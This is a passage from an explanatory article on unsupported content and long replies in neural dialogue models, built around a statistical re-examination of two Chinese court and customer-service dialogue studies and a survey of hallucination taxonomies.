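# Unsupported content and long replies as failures of neural dialogue models

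## How a dialogue model writes a reply and what it means for the reply to be supported

A neural dialogue model is a neural network that takes a conversation as input and produces the next reply as text. Around 2015 such models handled helpdesk chats and small talk, and the assistants of 2026 are far larger models of the same general kind. Their replies can state things that nothing in the conversation, or in the documents the model received, supports. For example, a model writing for a judge may bring in a legal provision that nobody mentioned, or a shop's model may offer a product option that the shop does not have. These errors are easy to miss because the models nearly always write fluent sentences. Replies also tend to get worse as they get longer. In *Cross Copy Network for Dialogue Generation*, Ji, Zhou and colleagues (2020) found both failures in models that wrote a judge's next utterance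 in Chinese lending disputes or a customer-service agent's next message at an online retailer. Ji and colleagues published a second study in 2021.

Researchers usually call the first failure hallucination. Some use that word only for false statements, though, and an unsupported statement can be true, so "unsupported content" is the safer term.

### One token at a time

A dialogue model writes a reply one token at a time, from left to right. A token is a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the network takes in the source (roughly, the conversation and whatever else the model has received) and the tokens already written, and computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software around the network then picks one token, either the most probable or a random draw from the distribution, adds it to the reply and runs the network again. The vocabulary includes a special end token,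 and the reply ends when the software picks it.

Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014), in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, set out the arithmetic for machine translation, and it carried over to dialogue unchanged. Write $x$ for the source and $y_1, \ldots, y_T$ for the tokens of the reply, the end token included. Then

$$P(\text{reply} \mid \text{source}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

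In their system each factor was a choice among 80,000 words.

Invented content depends on where the model's probabilities come from, not on its writing one word at a time. The model writes "The kettle comes in" before choosing a colour, but the formula is only the chain rule of probability, which holds for any distribution over texts. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this point and adds that human speakers also produce one word at a time.

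They come from training. Researchers collect conversations in which a person wrote the reply, and they adjust the network's parameters, also called its weights, so that the human reply becomes more probable. The quantity they minimise is the negative log-likelihood:

$$\text{loss} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(y_t \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{t-1})$$

Suppose a shop clerk answered "black and white", and the network gives "black" a probability of 0.5, then "and" 0.8, "white" 0.9 and the end token 0.95 (the numbers are invented). The whole reply has probability 0.342, and its loss, the sum of the four negative natural logarithms, is 1.07. Raising any of the four probabilities lowers the loss. Ji and colleagues trained their court and shop models on this loss plus a term that keeps the parameters small.

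Vinyals and Le (2015), in *A Neural Conversational Model*, applied the method to 30 million tokens of chats from an IT helpdesk. At each step, their network received the true earlier tokens during training but its own earlier output in use. It reached a perplexity of 8, which means its uncertainty was on average about the same as in an even choice among eight tokens. An older model based on counts of short word sequences reached 18. The sample sessions read surprisingly well, but in one of them a user reports trouble with a VPN on a Linux machine, and the model replies as if the user had said an "ssl vpn" was broken, although the user had not mentioned SSL. Vinyals and Le acknowledged that training a model to predict the next step does not capture the purpose of conversation, which is to exchange information over the longer term.

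### From encoder-decoders to assistants

These early systems were encoder-decoder networks. The encoder turned the source into a set of numbers, and the decoder wrote the reply from those numbers. Both were recurrent networks, which process tokens in order and carry a running state from each token to the next. Plain recurrent networks are hard to train on connections between distant words, so most researchers used the long short-term memory network (LSTM), a variant that retains information for longer. Sutskever and colleagues' LSTM still had to represent every sentence, whatever its length, with 8,000 numbers.

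Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected that this fixed-size summary was a bottleneck. Their attention mechanism keeps a separate vector for each source word. Before each output word, it computes weights over those vectors that add up to 1 and passes the weighted average to the decoder. On English-to-French translation, the score for overlap with human translations rose from 17.82 to 26.75. In one example, the English sentence concerned a doctor's right to admit patients to a hospital, based on his status as a health care worker. The network without attention translated the beginning well but ended with a phrase that means "according to his state of health", which is good French but isn't supported by anything in the English sentence.

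The transformer, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*, drops recurrence and uses attention throughout, so each position in the text can draw directly on other positions, however far away. As *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains, a recurrent network has to compute its states one after another, while a transformer can process all the positions of a training text at once, though the computation grows with the square of the text's length. When generating text, a transformer still writes one token at a time, using each token as input for the next. The 2020 court and shop models combine the two designs, with LSTM layers, attention and transformer layers in one encoder, and have a copy mechanism that can take words straight from the source.

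Today's assistants are mostly transformers that were pretrained on an enormous body of general text before being trained for conversation. Pretraining stores a great deal of factual knowledge in the weights. Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*, call this parametric memory and combine it with a second kind of memory, text that the system looks up when it receives a question. Their system searched 21 million 100-word chunks of Wikipedia and gave the generator the best matches along with the question, so each token's probability also depended on the retrieved passages.

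A system that retrieves documents still draws on information stored in its weights. On one benchmark, when no retrieved document contained the right answer, one such system still answered correctly 11.8% of the time. Some of those answers may have followed from clues in the documents, but the rest must have come from the weights or from lucky guesses.

Two further changes concern the model's input. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, trained GPT-3 to follow written instructions. They fine-tuned the pretrained model on replies that people had written as demonstrations, then had people rank its outputs, trained a second model to predict the rankings, and used those predictions as a reward. The input can now include an instruction such as "answer only from the catalogue" along with the customer's question. The second change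 was to let models use tools such as search. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) describes a model with under a billion parameters that learned to alternate between writing and searching. The model's average rate of exactly right answers over seven benchmarks rose from 9.2% to between 27% and 31%. Search results are added to the text the model uses to predict the next token.

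### Source, claim and support

The source of a reply is everything the reply may draw on: the conversation so far and any documents, records or tool results that the model received. Ghazvininejad, Brockett and colleagues (2017), in *A Knowledge-Grounded Neural Conversation Model*, already conditioned replies on both the conversation history and outside "facts". By convention, the source excludes the model's weights, because a customer or an auditor can read a product record but nobody can read a weight in the same way. *From Lookups to Lessons* (2026) trains an add-on memory to reproduce the effect that retrieved text has on a model's predictions, so that the model can later do without the retrieval. The same statement can then lose its support when the document is no longer attached, even though the model can still produce it.

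A claim is the smallest statement in a reply that someone can check by itself. A claim has support if it follows from the source, and the usual way to make "follows" precise is entailment: one text entails another if the second cannot be false while the first is true. Dziri, Kamalloo and colleagues (2022), in *FaithDial*, build their definition of a faithful reply on it. Let $K$ be the set of statements supplied to the model as knowledge. A reply $u$ is faithful with respect to $K$ if and only if

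$$\text{there is a non-empty } \Gamma \subseteq K \text{ such that } \Gamma \vDash u$$

where $\vDash$ stands for entailment. In words, some part of the supplied knowledge, and not an empty part, guarantees the reply.

Suppose a small shop's record for the Arden kettle has three entries: the kettle holds 1.7 litres, it comes in black and in white, and customers can return it within 30 days. A customer buying for an office of six asks about colours. If the model replies that the Arden comes in black and in white, the reply is faithful because the second entry entails it. The model might instead reply that the Arden comes in black, white and red. All three entries could be true even if there were no red Ardens, so no part of the record entails this reply, and it is not faithful. (It goes beyond the record without contradicting it, which is a further distinction.) The definition gives one verdict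 on the whole reply, even though the record supports two of its three claims.

A reply can be supported without copying the record. If the model told the customer that one full kettle fills six mugs of 250 millilitres, the first entry would entail it, though the record doesn't mention mugs. The definition also doesn't cover everything a model might properly say. For example, "Since you are buying for an office of six" follows from the customer's own message, which Dziri and colleagues treat as dialogue history, separate from $K$. It is supported if the source includes the conversation.

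A real source can also contradict itself. Suppose a forgotten page on the shop's site gives the return period as 14 days and no longer. No world makes both that page and the record true, so under the definition, taken literally, the two together entail any reply. No human rater would reason this way, but old pages are common enough that somebody has to decide which one counts. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want every evaluation to state that decision as a "conflict policy", along with the facts it checks claims against and which of those facts the model could see.

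In practice people judge support by a looser test. Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models*, ask whether an ordinary reader would accept the sentence "According to P, s", where P is the passage and s is the statement. The reader must expand a short reply into a full sentence before looking at the passage. In their example, a user asks how old George Harrison was when his first solo album came out, and the system answers that he was 25. The reader expands this by adding Harrison's name and the album's title. The answer passes even though the passage never gives his age, only his birth date, in February 1943, and the album's release date, in November 1968.

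### Why unsupported does not mean false

Whether a claim is supported depends on the record, even when the record no longer matches the stock. In the kettle dialogue, if a delivery of red Ardens arrived this morning and nobody has updated the record, the claim about red is now true but still unsupported. If the maker has withdrawn the white model and the record hasn't changed, "it comes in white" is false but fully supported. A faithful reply can therefore repeat an error in the record, so Rashkin and colleagues leave the quality of the source to a separate check.

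A claim can contradict its source and still be true. Liu and colleagues imagine a model that receives a passage that says Sherlock Holmes lives at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Summarisation researchers would probably call this reply a hallucination, but researchers who work on open-ended question answering might not.

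Formal definitions of hallucination also disagree. Under the FaithDial standard, the red kettle is an unfaithful addition, whatever is in the stockroom. Liu and colleagues sort claims into true, false and unknown, and count only the false ones as hallucinations. With the shop's record as the reference, the red kettle is unknown, so it doesn't count. Kalai and colleagues define hallucinations as plausible falsehoods, so the red kettle counts only if the claim turns out to be false. These differences are a reason to be wary of comparing hallucination rates from different papers before checking what each one counted.

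How much a true but unsupported claim matters depends on the setting. Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) observe in *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* that such claims can make a text more informative, and that researchers tolerate them more in dialogue than in summarisation because a chat partner should also be engaging. This tolerance seems reasonable for small talk about tennis, but much less so for a court or a shop, where the reader will act on the reply and has only the source to check it against.

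### What the training loss leaves out

The loss has no term that measures whether the source $x$ supports the reply. It depends on $x$ only through the probabilities the model assigns to the reply a human wrote. Suppose a stock record lists only black and white, but a clerk who knew the stockroom answered "black, white and red". Training on that answer raises the probability of "red" just as it raises the probability of "white". Newer systems use the same loss. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) uses it to fine-tune models on transcripts of tool use, including the tokens the tool returned, so those models are also trained to predict a tool's output.

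Later stages of training add other objectives, some of which affect whether replies are supported. When Ouyang and colleagues tested tasks in which the answer should contain nothing beyond the input, their model made things up 21% of the time, against 41% for GPT-3, so training on human preferences evidently discouraged unsupported content to some degree. The rewards in the small search-agent study measured how well the final answer matched a known one (and, in one variant, its format), so a right answer received the same reward whether it came from the model's weights or from the search results. Training can also reward factual accuracy directly, but *Features as Rewards* (2026) points out that this is expensive, because a single reply may contain several claims and a judging model may have to search for evidence on each.

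## Scoring relevance and fluency: the court and customer-service studies

Because the training loss does not measure whether a reply's content is supported, researchers have to examine replies after they are generated. Checking every claim is slow, and in 2020 a common method was to ask people to rate a sample of replies. Ji and colleagues did this with their court and shop models, then looked for common features among the worst-rated replies. A year later, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2021) did the same with a new model and mostly the same team in *A Neural Conversation Generation Model via Equivalent Shared Memory Investigation*. Both studies give percentages for unsupported content and for long replies, but these are shares of the failed replies, not of all replies.

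### The conversations

For the court study, the High People's Court of one Chinese province supplied clerks' records of 121,016 hearings about private loans. People with legal knowledge divided the records into 260,190 samples of about 14 utterances each. In each sample, the model receives what the judge, plaintiff and defendant have said so far and must write the judge's next utterance.

*AI-lead Court Debate Case Investigation* (Ji, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) includes an extract from a hearing of the same kind. The judge asks what a man borrowed money for. The plaintiff answers that it was to run a supermarket, and the defendant adds that people said the two were in the same circle. The judge asks, "Which circle?", learns that it was a gambling circle, and so asks the plaintiff whether the man gambled. Most of the judge's turns are short questions like these, and several make sense only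 in light of the previous turn.

The customer-service data came from JD.com, a large Chinese online retailer. For *The JDDC Corpus*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2019) collected just over a million conversations between its customers and after-sales staff. Ji and colleagues used 326,603 of them, and their model writes the staff member's next message. In one conversation printed in the 2019 paper, a customer wants to change a delivery address from Shanghai to another province, learns that this is impossible, and asks how long a refund takes. The staff member answers that it takes one working day for a WeChat balance, one to seven for a debit card, and one to fifteen for a credit card.

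None of the earlier messages contains these periods. The agent knew them or looked them up, but the 2020 model receives only the conversation and up to three similar ones that the system retrieves from the same dataset. Such gaps are probably common in this corpus. Its most frequent topics are warranty and return policy, delivery times, order changes and order status, and a good human answer to any of these may well depend on a record that the model doesn't receive.

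### Scores from 0 to 2

Ji and colleagues drew 300 samples at random from the test set, which was a tenth of the data. They do not state whether they drew 300 from each dataset or 300 in total. They recruited five raters, gave them basic training, and had them score every model's replies on two scales. For each conversation, the raters saw the models' replies in shuffled order.

| Score | Relevance | Fluency |
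|---|---|---|
| 2 | Closely related to the conversation so far, and meaningful | Reads well, with no grammatical errors |
| 1 | Contains some off-topic information | Readable, with slight grammatical errors |
| 0 | Off-topic or meaningless | Hard to read, or seriously ungrammatical |

An example from the 2021 study shows how a reply can be fluent but irrelevant. A customer who wants an invoice asks what information to provide, and the human agent answers that the invoice header and the tax number are enough. Two of the older models replied "Can I help you?", which is fluent but useless at this point, so it would presumably get 2 for fluency and 0 for relevance. Another gave the unclear reply that the shop's products have a floating policy. The Cross Copy Network, the 2020 model, replied that the invoice header was required. This is on topic but omits the tax number, and the rubric doesn't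 specify whether to deduct a point for such an omission.

To measure how far the raters agreed, Ji and colleagues report kappa, a statistic that corrects for agreement by chance. If $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce, then

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The values range from 0.48 to 0.82 across the models and scales, which Ji and colleagues describe as middle to upper agreement. If two raters would agree on 37% of replies by chance, a plausible figure for three levels, a kappa of 0.48 means they chose the same level 67% of the time, and 0.82 means 89%. For the best versions of the Cross Copy Network, kappa is between 0.66 and 0.72, so the ratings are reasonably consistent.

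The table gives mean scores for some of the models. The last two rows come from the 2021 study, and both of those models also use similar conversations.

| Model | Court relevance | Court fluency | Service relevance | Service fluency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| Transformer | 1.02 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 1.42 |
| Pointer-generator network, which copies from the conversation | 1.06 | 1.47 | 0.96 | 1.52 |
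| Cross Copy Network, best version | 1.12 | 1.69 | 1.01 | 1.77 |
| Exemplar encoder-decoder, best version | 1.11 | 1.62 | 1.07 | 1.65 |
| Deep Reading Memory Network, three similar conversations | 1.15 | 1.74 | 1.09 | 1.72 |

Every model scores higher on fluency than on relevance, and the gap is large for the better models. Ji and colleagues write that the Cross Copy Network beat the older models by a big margin on both scales. The fluency scores support this, since it leads the pointer-generator network by 0.22 in the court study and 0.25 in the customer-service study, but its leads on relevance are only 0.06 and 0.05. If the scores of individual replies have a standard deviation of 0.6 (an assumption, since the study doesn't report one), the difference between two means of 300 replies each has a standard error of about 0.05. The relevance leads could therefore easily be chance, although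 the comparison is somewhat more precise than this estimate because the models were scored on the same conversations.

The automatic scores suggest a bigger improvement. BLEU measures how many short word sequences a reply shares with the human-written one, and on the court dialogues it rose from 18.75 for the pointer-generator network to 24.75 for the Cross Copy Network. Apparently a model's replies can come much closer to the wording of real judges while raters find them hardly more relevant.

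Comparing the two years is harder. In 2021 the raters were five researchers in language processing, and the team dropped the highest and lowest scores and averaged the other three. Yet the rows for the older models match those of 2020 to the second decimal, including the kappas. New ratings under a new procedure would be unlikely to match everywhere, so the team probably reused the old rows. In that case, the old and new models may have had different raters and samples, and the Deep Reading Memory Network's lead of 0.03 in court relevance means very little.

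### What a mean of 1.12 leaves open

A mean score doesn't tell a court or a shop how often the model fails. Take the Cross Copy Network's mean relevance of 1.12 in court, and let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the shares of ratings at 0, 1 and 2. Then

$$p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1 \qquad \text{and} \qquad p_1 + 2p_2 = 1.12$$

Subtracting one equation from the other gives $p_2 = p_0 + 0.12$, and so $p_1 = 0.88 - 2p_0$. Since $p_1$ cannot be negative, $p_0$ cannot exceed 0.44. Any value from 0 to 0.44 fits the mean:

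| Ratings of 0 | Ratings of 1 | Ratings of 2 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 88% | 12% | 1.12 |
| 20% | 48% | 32% | 1.12 |
| 44% | 0% | 56% | 1.12 |

A model that matches the top row strays slightly from the topic in most replies but never leaves it entirely, while one that matches the bottom row is off-topic or meaningless nearly half the time and excellent otherwise. This difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding whether to use such a model.

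By the same calculation, at most 15.5% of the court fluency ratings, which average 1.69, were zeros. A reply fails if it scores 0 on either scale, so the failure rate is highest if no reply scores 0 on both. It could therefore be as high as 59.5% in court and 61% in customer service. The LSTM is the only model in the table whose means rule out good performance. Its mean relevance in court was 0.54, so at least 46% of its relevance ratings there must have been zeros.

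### The features of failed replies

A reply fails if its relevance score or its fluency score equals 0. Five raters score each reply, and in the 2020 study Ji and colleagues do not explain how they combine the five scores. If they averaged all five, a reply scores exactly 0 only when every rater gives it 0. Under the 2021 procedure, at least four of the five must give it 0, because only one higher score is dropped. A reply that three raters call off-topic (0) and two rate at 1 therefore scores 0.33 and passes.

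Suppose each rater independently has a 70% chance of giving a poor reply a 0. The reply then fails 53% of the time if four zeros are enough, but only 17% of the time if all five raters must give a 0. The count of failures probably includes only replies that nearly every rater rejected and leaves out most of the dubious ones.

Ji and colleagues then report what share of the failed replies had certain features. The 2021 figures are for the Deep Reading Memory Network.

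| Study | Feature of the failed replies | Court | Customer service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | Information found in neither the conversation nor the similar cases | 53% | 47% |
| 2020 | Long sentences, for example over 30 words | 23% | 36% |
| 2021 | Rare words, or words found in neither the conversation nor the similar one | 45% | 43% |
| 2021 | Specific product attributes | not reported | 42% |

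Unsupported information appeared in 53% of the model's failed replies, not 53% of all its replies. Replies that failed and contained unsupported information would make up 5.3% of all replies if one in ten failed, or 21% if four in ten did. The study doesn't report how many replies failed, and the mean scores are consistent with almost any number.

If the team rounded in the usual way, the percentages set a minimum for that number. The smallest group in which whole numbers of replies round to 53% and 23% has 30 members (16 and 7 of them), so at least 30 court replies failed. For 47% and 36%, the smallest group has 36, so at least 36 customer-service replies failed. If only 30 court replies failed, a 95% interval for the 53% figure would run from 36% to 70%, and the difference between 53% in court and 47% in customer service would be well within chance.

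The features may also overlap. The court example that Ji and colleagues quote for missing information is 53 words long in English and could well exceed 30 in Chinese, which would put it under both headings.

The fall in the court share from 53% to 45% does not show that the newer model added less unsupported information. The category changed between the studies, and the 2021 version also includes words that are merely rare. A share can also fall while the number of errors rises. A model with 16 such replies among 30 failures has a share of 53%, and one with 27 among 60 has a share of 45%, although it made 11 more errors of this kind.

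To learn whether a feature goes along with failure, one has to know how common it is among all replies. Bayes' rule gives the connection:

$$P(\text{fails} \mid \text{long}) = \frac{P(\text{long} \mid \text{fails}) \times P(\text{fails})}{P(\text{long})}$$

The study reports only the share of failed court replies that are over 30 words, which is 23%. If 10% of all court replies fail and 5% are that long, then 46% of the long replies fail, compared with 8% of the others. If 10% fail but 23% are that long, then long and short replies both fail 10% of the time.

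The average utterance in the 2021 study's test data has 7.6 words in court and 9.8 in customer service, which limits how many utterances can be long. Even if every utterance had either 31 words or one, only 22% of the court utterances and 29% of the customer-service utterances could have 31. Real conversations aren't split between these two lengths, so the true shares must be much lower. Long sentences made up 23% of the failures in court and 36% in customer service, so they were probably over-represented.

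One reservation is that the averages cover everyone in the conversation, and a judge explaining the parties' rights speaks for longer than a defendant who answers "No". Another is that Ji and colleagues write of the long sentence "to be generated", which could mean the human reply the model should have matched rather than the reply it wrote. If so, a model that wrote "Can I help you?" instead of a 35-word explanation might count as failing on a long sentence.

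The base rate is also missing for unsupported information, and there is no average to use in its place. If half of the replies that passed also contained information from outside the conversation and the similar cases, then 53% among the failures would not be unusual.

### Long replies in the 2021 study

In the 2021 study, Ji and colleagues looked at length again, but this time they counted only replies with a fluency score of 0 and defined "long" as over 10 words. They give the counts for three models, which makes the uncertainty easier to work out. The 95% intervals here are Wilson intervals, which suit small samples.

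| Model | Zero-fluency replies | Of these, over 10 words | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Reading Memory Network | 14 | 11 | 78.6% | 52% to 92% |
| Cross Copy Network | 20 | 17 | 85% | 64% to 95% |
| Exemplar encoder-decoder | 25 | 23 | 92% | 75% to 98% |

Ji and colleagues take the lower share as proof that their new model is superior even in very hard cases, but the intervals overlap heavily. If the new model and the exemplar encoder-decoder had the same underlying share, chance would produce a difference at least this large about one time in three. A model could also lower the share of long replies among its failures by failing on more short ones, so a low share isn't a merit in itself.

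The totals are better evidence for the new model. If each model had 300 rated replies, then 4.7% of the Deep Reading Memory Network's replies scored 0 for fluency, against 6.7% for the Cross Copy Network and 8.3% for the exemplar encoder-decoder. If the counts cover 300 replies from each dataset, the percentages are half as large. Neither study reports anything closer to an error rate. Even so, a gap as wide as the one between 14 and 25 replies scoring 0 would arise by chance about one time in fifteen.

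The obvious conclusion from the table is that long replies fail more often. It needs the same base rate as before, the share of all replies that are over 10 words. Here is the Deep Reading Memory Network again, with 300 replies and three assumed values of that share:

| Assumed share of replies over 10 words | Failures among long replies | Failures among short replies |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 11 of 90 (12.2%) | 3 of 210 (1.4%) |
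| 79% | 11 of 237 (4.6%) | 3 of 63 (4.8%) |
| 90% | 11 of 270 (4.1%) | 3 of 30 (10.0%) |

Of the 14 failures, 11 were long replies. If 30% of all replies were long, a long reply would be nearly nine times as likely to fail as a short one. If 79% were long, long and short replies would be about equally likely to fail, and if 90% were long, short replies would be more likely to fail.

With averages of 7.6 and 9.8 words per utterance, a share of long replies around 30% is much more believable than 79%. In court, the average rules out any share above 66%. Longer replies therefore probably did fail more often on fluency, at least if the models wrote at about the length that people do. It is unclear how much more often, because even with the share fixed at 30%, the interval of 52% to 92% for the new model gives a ratio anywhere between 2.6 and 28. This also doesn't show that length itself causes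 the failures, since a long reply may be the answer to a harder question.

### A legal provision and a product template

The examples that Ji and colleagues quote are the only direct evidence of what the 53% and 47% consist of. The court example concerns Articles 44 and 45 of China's Civil Procedure Law. In its wording, if certain circumstances apply to the judges on the panel or to the clerk, the parties "have the right to apply for their evasion orally or in writing". "Evasion" is a literal translation of *huibi*, the relevant chapter's heading in the Chinese text, the National People's Congress' *中华人民共和国民事诉讼法* (2017). The usual English word is recusal, a judge's withdrawal from a case because of a possible conflict of interest.

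The provisions are real and appear in the National People's Congress' *Civil Procedure Law of China (2017)*, the English text of the version in force in 2020. Under Article 44, judges must withdraw if they are a party to the case, a close relative of a party or otherwise interested in the outcome. The parties may request this orally or in writing, and the rule also covers clerks. Article 45 requires a party to give reasons and to apply at the start of the trial, or before the end of the arguments if the reason comes to light later. The sentence is therefore accurate, but it is also routine, because Article 137 requires the presiding judge to open each hearing by telling the parties their rights and asking whether they want anyone to withdraw.

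If nobody had mentioned these articles and no retrieved case contained them, the sentence was unsupported, though true at the time. In the version in force since January 2024, the National People's Congress' *Civil Procedure Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), recusal is in Articles 47 and 48, and Articles 44 and 45 cover who presides over a panel of judges and how the panel votes. A model that learned from the old transcripts and wrote the same sentence today would cite the wrong articles, and a rater could not notice without the current law at hand.

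The score of 0 for such a sentence is odd, but timing may explain it. A judge ought to say the sentence at the opening of a hearing, but halfway through an argument about interest payments it would be off-topic, even if correct. Ji and colleagues don't print the surrounding conversation, so a reader can't tell whether the reply came at the wrong time. If it did, we would learn little from its score about the harm done by unsupported content.

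More basically, it is unclear who wrote the sentence. Ji and colleagues introduce it as an example of what happens when the "generated sentence" contains information from outside the conversation and the similar cases. Taken at face value, this means the model wrote it. But they then say that information about law and products might require outside expert knowledge. This fits better if the real judge said the quoted sentence and the model, lacking that knowledge, wrote something else.

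The 2021 examples have the same ambiguity. One is "Your order was successfully intercepted", with the explanation that "intercepted" is a rare word and appears in neither the current conversation nor the similar one. A model would find such a word hard to produce, because it has rarely seen it in training and cannot copy it from either conversation. The sentence therefore looks more like a target reply that the model failed to produce than something it made up.

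Whether these replies count as hallucination depends on who wrote them. If the model did, about half of the failed replies contained unsupported content. If they are human replies that the model should have matched, the same percentages measure how often it lacked the knowledge it needed. The model's own replies in those cases might have been invented, or they might have been empty phrases such as "Can I help you?", which are irrelevant but assert nothing. The wording of the 2020 study suggests that the model wrote the replies, but not clearly enough to rely on.

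The customer-service example is an apology that the shop cannot refund the customer with the required product, with a bracketed list of five slots (price, style, brand, specification and colour) in place of the product's description. The way the corpus was made may partly explain the slots. To protect privacy, Chen and colleagues replaced all numbers with one placeholder and order numbers with another, so a model trained on the corpus would learn to write placeholders too. That explains a missing price but not a missing colour or brand. More likely, Ji and colleagues were summarising a set of similar replies in which the model got one or another of these attributes wrong.

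The template contains no price or colour to check. The only claim left is that the shop cannot give the refund, which concerns the shop's policy or the customer's order. That claim may well be the most important part of the sentence, but the example is meant to illustrate the attributes.

The best example of a product claim is a sentence from 2021 that gives a computer's hard disk as 500G and its memory as 16G. If no one had supplied these figures, they could lead a customer to buy the wrong machine. But it is unclear how the digits got into the corpus, since its makers had replaced all numbers.

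The question in the 2021 courtroom example is why the party waited until today to submit the application for investigation and evidence collection. The wording implies that someone submitted such an application today. If no one did, the question contains an invented fact. Since the court model writes mostly questions, its unsupported content will often be implied rather than stated, which makes it easy to overlook.

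The category is also too narrow because it treats information as present if it appears in a similar case, even though it may not hold in the current one. Suppose the system retrieves another customer's conversation, in which the agent promised a refund to a WeChat balance within one working day, and the model repeats the promise to a customer who paid by credit card. The reply would not fall under the 47%, because the promise appears in the retrieved conversation, but that conversation does not entail that this customer will have the money in a day.

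### Unsupported replies that score 2 and 2

The rubric does not cover whether a reply's content is supported. A reply must be closely related to the conversation and meaningful to score 2 on relevance, and it must read well to score 2 on fluency. The shop's record has no red kettle, but the reply that the Arden kettle comes in black, white and red is on topic, informative and grammatical, so it deserves a 2 on both measures and is not counted as a failure.

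Raters could also miss a mistake about refunds, such as a model telling the JD.com customer that money takes three working days to reach any kind of card. To catch it, they would need the shop's refund policy, but neither study describes giving raters such records. Ji and colleagues also don't report that any of the raters had legal training, though they mention it for the people who prepared the court data. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out these mistakes, because five people who accept the same wrong refund period agree perfectly, which raises kappa.

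Automatic scores such as BLEU do not solve the problem of detecting unsupported content. "Black, white and red" shares most of its words with the correct answer, "black and white", so it gets a better overlap score than a correct reply in different words, such as "There are two colours, a dark one and a light one". BLEU cannot give extra weight to the wrong word, "red", even though it could send a customer to the shop for a kettle that isn't there.

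The 53% and 47% therefore describe unsupported information only in replies that were also irrelevant or ungrammatical. This could leave out many cases. In a hypothetical set of 300 replies, 60 fail, and 32 of those (53%) contain unsupported information. If one in five of the 240 replies that passed also contained an unsupported claim, there would be 48 more such replies, and the error analysis would have found only 32 of 80. These numbers are invented, apart from the 53%, but nothing in the studies rules them out.

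The replies this scoring misses are also the more dangerous ones. A customer who receives an off-topic or garbled message will ask again or look for a human agent, but will probably believe a clear, relevant answer that gives the wrong refund period. As models become more fluent and better at staying on topic, fewer replies score 0 on either scale, so the scores improve even if the number of unsupported claims stays the same.

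## The kinds of unsupported content

Relevance and fluency scores don't detect unsupported claims that read well, so researchers also label such claims directly, but they disagree about what to label. Suppose an online shop's record for a laptop, the Tarn 14, has two entries: it comes in silver and black, and customers can return it for a full refund within 14 days of delivery. A customer asks the shop's assistant about colours and refunds. The same wrong answer can be a contradiction, an addition, a factual error or no hallucination at all, depending on the classification used.

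### Contradictions and additions

In their survey of hallucination, Ji and colleagues (not the team behind the court study) distinguish two types. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, while an extrinsic one adds something the source neither supports nor contradicts. If the assistant writes that the customer has 30 days to return the laptop, the hallucination is intrinsic, because the record gives 14. A claim that refunds take three working days is extrinsic, because the record gives no refund time. "It also comes in blue" is also extrinsic if the colour list might be incomplete.

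Some later papers define "intrinsic" and "extrinsic" differently. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), *HalluLens* (2025) defines a reply as intrinsic if the information supplied with the question doesn't support it, and extrinsic if the model's training data doesn't. The blue laptop is intrinsic under that definition, and also under *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), where the type covers any reply that contradicts or "oversteps" the input. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Cossio, 2025) limits "intrinsic" to contradictions of the input and "extrinsic" to conflicts with the training data or reality, so the blue laptop is neither if the Tarn 14 really does come in blue.

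The survey's definitions are easier for a shop to apply because they require only the record and the reply, not the model's training data, which the shop can't inspect.

### Replies that need no source

Much of what a good assistant writes has no source and doesn't need one. "Hello", "Happy to help" and "Is it for work or for study?" assert nothing about the laptop, so it makes no sense to ask whether the record entails them. Summaries contain little such text, which is one reason that classifying everything as supported or unsupported suits them better than conversations.

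Dziri, Rashkin and colleagues (2021) put such replies in a separate class in *Evaluating Attribution in Dialogue Systems*. They built a benchmark, BEGIN, to test automatic metrics. It contains about 12,000 replies from four dialogue systems, each trained on three collections of conversations with background documents. Three annotators sorted each reply into one of three classes by majority vote. "It comes in silver and black" would be fully attributable if the document supported all of it. A reply is not attributable if the document doesn't support every part of it, as with "silver, black and blue". A generic reply, such as "Sorry, I'm not sure about that", would fit almost any conversation. About 70% of the replies were not attributable, 24% were fully attributable and 6% were generic.

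The "not attributable" class groups together the blue laptop, the 30-day return period and a stray remark about printers. In a pilot, Dziri and colleagues tried to separate relevant additions, contradictions and off-topic statements, but found the boundaries too hard to define and annotate. This difficulty is a reason to be somewhat cautious about papers that report intrinsic and extrinsic rates separately.

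Opinions and offers are harder to classify than greetings because they often include or imply a factual claim. "I like the silver one best" needs no source, but "most customers prefer the silver one" does. "Shall I send your refund now?" is an offer, but it implies that the customer is entitled to a refund and that the assistant can send it. In one of the survey's examples, a chat about tennis, the model receives a sentence that names four leading players and replies that it likes Djokovic, who has played in the world's top ten. To judge this reply fairly, a rater has to separate the preference from the ranking, because only the ranking needs a source and the supplied sentence doesn't provide one.

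### Whether a true addition is an error

Suppose the assistant correctly adds that the law also gives online buyers a right to cancel, but the shop's record doesn't mention the law. Researchers disagree about whether the assistant has made an error.

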